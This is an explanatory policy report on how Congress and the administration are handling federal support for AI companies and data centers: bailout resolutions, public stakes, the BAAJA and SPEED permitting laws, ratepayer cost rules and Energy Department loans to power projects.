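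A binding ban would be more believable but also more dangerous. A sound bank can run out of cash if all its customers want their money at once, and an emergency loan can keep it from selling good assets at very low prices. The Fed can often make such loans without losing money, because the bank can repay once the panic passes. Warren and her colleagues described just this kind of panic in January.

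Casar's resolution opposes special assistance to rescue insolvent AI companies or "financial firms with exposure to the artificial intelligence sector", but it is unclear whether "insolvent" also applies to the financial firms. If it does, then as applied to the Fed's emergency lending, the resolution mostly repeats existing law. If it doesn't, the House would also be opposing emergency loans to sound banks, since nearly every large bank has some money in AI. The sponsors probably meant only insolvent financial firms, because they refer to them elsewhere in the text.

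It would be better to refuse aid to AI companies and their shareholders while letting the Fed lend to solvent banks against good collateral. An AI company's customers can usually switch to another provider, as Sacks pointed out when he ruled out a bailout. But AI companies would still benefit if the Fed accepted data-center debt as collateral at a generous price, so Congress could usefully require the Fed to value that debt cautiously.

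All the resolution's original sponsors are Democrats, but the idea could appeal to Republicans who oppose corporate subsidies. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) argued that Republicans should embrace it. Bolt is a commentator, not a member of Congress, so his support is weak evidence of how Republicans would vote.

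### Would a public stake share the gains or create a backstop?

Public ownership would change the terms of federal support rather than forbid it. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed a form of it for AI, and President Trump talked in June 2026 about taking stakes. At OpenAI, Lehane supported a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests on the public's behalf, and Altman was open to publicly owned computing capacity.

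In August 2025 the Trump administration set a precedent in the chip industry by taking a stake of about 10% in Intel, paying largely with grants already awarded to the company under the CHIPS and Science Act. Sanders welcomed the plan, having argued in 2022 that chipmakers should give taxpayers a return on their subsidies. Some Republicans disliked it, including Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who called it a step toward socialism.

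Whether taxpayers gain or lose money depends on how the government gets its stake. Suppose it pays $2 billion for a tenth of an AI company worth $20 billion. If the company triples in value, the stake is worth $6 billion, and if the company fails, taxpayers lose the $2 billion. If the company has to give up the shares for free, taxpayers risk no money, but the existing owners bear the cost and may invest less.

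The government could also ask for warrants in return for a loan guarantee. Warrants are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The expected loss on the guarantee in the earlier example was $600 million, so warrants worth at least that much would fairly compensate taxpayers for the risk on average, though they would probably be worthless if the borrower defaulted.

A government stake is risky because lenders may see it as a promise of rescue. If the company were about to fail, officials might be tempted to put in more money to avoid having to explain why they had lost the public's investment. The company would then have an implicit backstop that nobody had voted for. If that backstop cut the interest rate on $50 billion of debt by one percentage point, the company would save $500 million a year.

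Lenders can expect a government rescue even without a public stake. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had an implicit backstop even though private investors owned them. But a public stake would probably strengthen that expectation, especially if the government held a large share of one company. A fund with small, passive stakes in many companies would share the gains with less risk of encouraging lenders to expect a rescue, since it would lose little if any one of them failed. It would do less to prevent a rescue of the whole industry, because a general crash would hit all its investments together.

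The government could own computing capacity, as Altman suggested, without becoming a shareholder in OpenAI. But taxpayers would bear the risk that the chips quickly became outdated, and the government might depend on OpenAI to rent them. A public stake in AI companies would create a conflict of interest, because the government would be regulating companies whose profits it shared.

Casar opposed capital injections for insolvent AI companies, but the resolution would not stop the government from buying shares in healthy ones.

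### What do the November 2026 elections change?

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026 (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, 2026, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, Associated Press; Ax, Layne and Lange, 2026, *Democrats capture Congress in sweeping setback for Trump*, Reuters). Sponsors will have to reintroduce both the disclosure bill and the resolution in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027.

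The resolution would be easier to pass because it needs only a House majority. Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress, according to Manríquez. The disclosure bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. American Banker's *Q&A* (2026) noted that Democrats do not have those majorities. Any binding limit on the Fed or the Exchange Stabilization Fund would face the same obstacles.

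Committee chairs can do more on their own. The law firm K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicted more investigations under Democratic control. Warren is next in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee. As chair, she could schedule the hearing with Bessent that she asked Tim Scott to hold. With the committee's support, she could also subpoena records of any talks about a backstop, instead of sending letters that the White House and OpenAI can ignore.

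The leadership of the House Financial Services Committee is less certain. Waters is the senior Democrat, but Representative Sean Casten of Illinois is challenging her. Lobbyists considered him the underdog in November, according to American Banker. On December 5, Waters was still campaigning to keep her post, according to Political Wire's *Maxine Waters Pushes to Keep Her Post* (2026). She told American Banker that she was "very interested in private equity, AI and asset managers", so if she wins, the committee is likely to examine the lenders behind the data centers as well as the AI companies.

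## Which help for data centers do both parties support, and where does agreement end?

Congress has been more willing to speed up construction for the AI industry than to support its borrowing. President Trump signed a major permitting law on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The law, known as BAAJA, speeds up federal approval of the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that data centers rely on. Although its name includes "Bipartisan", most Democrats in both chambers voted against it. Members agree much more widely that data centers should pay for the extra power equipment they need, but they disagree on how to require it.

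### Why data centers depend on federal permits

Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expected the share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). A company can often build a data center with only state and local approval, but supplying its power usually involves federal agencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the prices and rules for sending electricity between states, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and other agencies issue permits when a pipeline or power line crosses federal land or wetlands.

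The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires an agency to study a major project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents can sue if they think the study was inadequate. A review can take years, and a lawsuit can add more.

Unlike a loan guarantee, faster approval moves no loan risk to the Treasury. A developer that gets its permit two years earlier starts earning sooner and pays less interest during construction, but its lenders still take the loss if it defaults.

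This help may burden other people, however. Neighbors get less time to object to a pipeline or a gas plant, and a utility's other customers, known as ratepayers, may have to help pay for new equipment. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines for a new data center and recovers the money from all its customers over many years. If the data center pays 40%, everyone else pays $300 million. If the data center shuts down after paying only $50 million, the others could owe $450 million for lines they may not need. Ratepayers would then bear much the same risk that taxpayers bear under a federal guarantee, even though Congress never voted on one.

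### The SPEED Act

Representatives Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, introduced the SPEED Act (H.R. 4776), the House's main permitting bill, in 2025. It would make many projects that supply data centers easier to approve, though it does not single out data centers.

The bill would reduce the number of federal decisions that need a NEPA review, according to a Congressional Research Service summary in Congress Docket's *On Passage* (2025). An agency could not require a review solely because a project receives federal money. If Congress lent money to data centers, that rule might let some of them avoid a federal environmental review.

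The bill would also make it harder to challenge a project in court. Opponents would have 150 days to sue, instead of the general federal limit of six years. They would need to have raised their concerns during the public comment period and to show that the project would harm them directly. A court that found a mistake in the review could tell the agency to fix it but could not cancel the approval in the meantime. This would protect developers from losing a permit halfway through construction, but a project could be finished before the agency had corrected a serious error.

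The SPEED Act had a sponsor from each party, but few Democrats voted for it when the House passed it by 221 votes to 196 on December 18, 2025. Republicans voted 210 to 1 in favor and Democrats 195 to 11 against, according to the roll call in House Republican Cloakroom's *Thursday December 18th 2025* (2025).

Republicans disagreed about how far to weaken environmental review. Eight joined nearly every Democrat to defeat an amendment by Representative Chip Roy of Texas on which effects are significant enough to require a full environmental impact statement. The House also voted 220 to 205 to reject a proposal to exclude emotional, aesthetic and recreational harm as grounds for suing, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 4776* (2025).

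Wind power caused a different dispute. The SPEED Act was meant to stop administrations from revoking permits, which appealed to renewable energy companies. Shortly before the vote, Republican opponents of offshore wind won a change that let the Trump administration keep acting against those projects. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, then withdrew its support.

### How the Senate reached a deal

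Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah led the Senate negotiations on permitting with Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. The two Democrats broke off talks in December 2025, days after the House vote, when the administration halted five offshore wind projects already under construction. They saw little point in speeding up permits if the president could then block projects he disliked.

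The senators announced a deal on September 30, 2026, according to ABC News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* (2026). Their bill, BAAJA, was almost 500 pages long. Like the SPEED Act, it limits the length and scope of environmental reviews, and it also gives opponents 150 days to sue over energy projects, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

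But Democrats got more from the Senate bill. Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that it makes permits harder to revoke, gives the federal government more authority over where some interstate power lines go, and requires data centers to pay for grid upgrades. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supported it, as did renewable energy developers and the oil and gas industry.

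The Senate passed BAAJA on November 19, and the House passed it on December 1. The table compares those votes with the earlier vote on the SPEED Act and the House vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill about data centers' power costs.

| Bill and chamber | Total vote | Democrats for | Democrats against | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED Act, House | 221–196 | 11 | 195 | Senate passed BAAJA instead |
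| Ratepayer Protection Act, House | 417–3 | Nearly all | 3 at most | Blocked in the Senate |
| BAAJA, Senate | 62–33 | 15 | 31, counting independents who sit with them | Law |
| BAAJA, House | 249–176 | 46 | 165 | Law |

About a third of the Senate Democrats who voted, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, supported BAAJA, as did just over a fifth of those in the House. That is much more Democratic support than the SPEED Act had, but still a minority of the party. Only two Republican senators and eleven House Republicans voted no, according to Edwards and CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

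House Democratic leaders argued that the bill "guts" NEPA, weakens the rights of Native American tribes and does not guarantee that the administration will approve low-carbon energy. Some Democrats also wanted to wait until January, when their party would control Congress and could write a different bill. Supporters of the current bill replied that Trump would be unlikely to sign a different one, which is a good point because Democrats will not be able to override a veto.

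OpenAI's October 2025 letter had asked for faster permitting, so the company got part of what it wanted. But this is weak evidence that Congress wants to support AI companies in particular, because the law also helps public transit, pipelines and renewable energy. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejected the claims that BAAJA does nothing for data centers and that it is an unqualified gift to them.

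### Who should pay for new power equipment?

Voters have given members of both parties a strong reason to act on electricity bills. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Heatmap News polling found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

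The House had already responded in September, when it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, by 417 votes to 3. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, led the bill, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). A clear majority of each party supported the bill, but it would not require much.

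The House bill would require each state's utility regulator to consider making data centers with demand of at least 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the power plants and lines built for them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* explained that regulators could then decide against it. Members could therefore vote to protect households without deciding how much any data center would pay. Both of the bill's leaders and many of its Republican co-sponsors were in competitive races, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

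Heinrich blocked the bill in the Senate the same month because he thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). He offered an alternative, and two weeks later he and his colleagues announced BAAJA. Its stronger rule requires utilities to charge data centers more for using the transmission system and use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges. States can add further protections.

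The consulting firm Grid Strategies estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs under these rules, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Heinrich's office described this as a total for the next decade. An extra $3.5 billion a year would save each of roughly 130 million American households about $27 a year if all of it went to them, and less if businesses shared it. That would help, but few people would notice it on their bills. The estimate depends on how many data centers companies build. Arnold Ventures, a public policy philanthropy, supported the research.

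A data center's fair share is also hard to work out. Regulators can easily trace a short line to the one site it serves, but as Paullin (2026) noted in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, a regional upgrade may benefit several states and many kinds of customers. A utility may also use the same upgrade to replace old equipment. If data centers pay for the whole upgrade, other customers get those improvements for free, but if they pay only for their own connections, households may be subsidizing them.

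Some members want tougher rules than BAAJA's. In February 2026, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would guarantee that data centers do not raise consumers' electricity rates, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026). It would also set rules on where new data centers could get their power. One sponsor from each party does not show broad support. Portuondo and Davidson described the House vote in September as the first time a major bill on data centers' costs had advanced in Congress, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not moved far by then. Hawley was one of the two Republican senators who later voted against BAAJA.

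The Power for the People Act, proposed by Democrats Representative Paul Tonko of New York and Senator Chris Van Hollen, would require FERC to make data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they cause. Grid operators could also delay or refuse a connection that would make power less reliable or affordable, according to Tonko's *Section by Section for Power for the People Act*. This authority would protect ratepayers better than a charge alone, because a region with too few power plants cannot immediately get more power, even if data centers pay for it. But it would also let grid operators slow the AI buildout, which Republican leaders want to speed up.

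Even BAAJA's cost rule may end up narrower than its supporters promised. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt some data centers from paying for grid upgrades. The exemption covers sites that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services, according to Johnson (2026) in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, an article on the climate advocacy site Hill Heat.

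The environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the exemption could cover cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT, but acknowledged that the effect was uncertain. If regulators adopted that broad reading, many of the companies the rule was meant to charge could avoid it. No senator objected when the Senate passed S. 5848 by unanimous consent, though some may not have supported the exemption. The House was likely to vote on the bill on December 8 and would need a two-thirds majority to pass it.

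### Which energy sources, and should building pause?

Republicans and Democrats who voted for BAAJA often wanted different things from it. Portuondo (2026) reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Whitehouse hoped it would lead to more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support. The administration predicted $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, but companies and officials will decide how much of that goes to gas, nuclear, wind or solar.

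Environmentalists also disagreed about the bill. *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) reported that some clean energy advocates thought faster permits were essential for replacing fossil fuels. Wind and solar farms are often far from cities and need long new power lines. The Sierra Club opposed the bill because it would also help fossil fuel projects, and a campaigner at Oil Change International warned that data centers would provide "a backdoor for fossil fuels to enter the grid".

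The same law could lead to more gas or more wind power. A data center that needs power within two years may choose gas if a new transmission line to a wind farm would take ten. Faster permits for the line would make wind more competitive, but only if the administration approves it. BAAJA's limits on revoking permits help developers that already have one much more than wind companies that are still waiting.

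Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez have gone further and proposed a temporary national ban on building new data centers. Sanders first called for one in December 2025, arguing that the public needed time to decide how AI should develop. Food & Water Watch has worked with them on the legislation, according to E&E News. A pause would stop new demand from raising electricity prices while Congress worked on better rules, but it would also hold back companies willing to pay all their own costs. It could also push some construction abroad, which members who see AI as a race with China would find hard to accept.

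Neither party shows signs of majority support for a federal moratorium. The local ballot results are good evidence that many voters do not want a data center nearby, but a voter can oppose one in town without supporting a nationwide moratorium.

### Does a federal loan to a nuclear plant count as backing AI?

The government already uses its credit to help power companies that supply data centers. On November 18, 2025, the day Warren asked the White House what assistance it planned for AI companies, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation Energy. The loan will help the company restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which was called Three Mile Island Unit 1 when it closed in 2019. Microsoft had agreed in September 2024 to buy the plant's power for 20 years to match the electricity its data centers in the region use.

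The administration made this loan under existing powers, without a vote in Congress. Congress had set up the department's loan program in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, with votes from both parties, and Republicans broadened it in their 2025 tax and spending law without any Democratic votes. The loan therefore does not show what either party in Congress would approve for AI today.

The loan indirectly supports AI infrastructure, but it is not a backstop for an AI company. Taxpayers lose money if Constellation, a large and profitable power company, fails to repay. If Microsoft stopped buying the plant's electricity, Constellation could sell it to someone else. That makes the plant much safer to lend against than AI chips, which may be worth little after a few years.

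The loan probably did not decide whether the plant would reopen, either, because Constellation had committed to the project, at an estimated cost of $1.6 billion, more than a year earlier. If federal credit lowered the interest rate by one percentage point, it would save the company $10 million a year. Constellation would probably keep most of that saving, since Microsoft had already signed its contract.

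A month before the Crane loan, the department guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. The guarantee is similar to the federal transmission loans OpenAI requested. Data centers are one reason the region needs more capacity, but the lines will also serve homes and factories, so there is a good case for the guarantee even if AI demand is lower than expected.

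A federal loan for a gas plant with no grid connection, built to supply a single OpenAI site, would be very different. The plant's owner would depend on OpenAI for all its income, so if OpenAI stopped paying, the owner might default and leave taxpayers with the loss. That would come close to the backstop Altman said OpenAI did not want, even though the borrower would be a power company.
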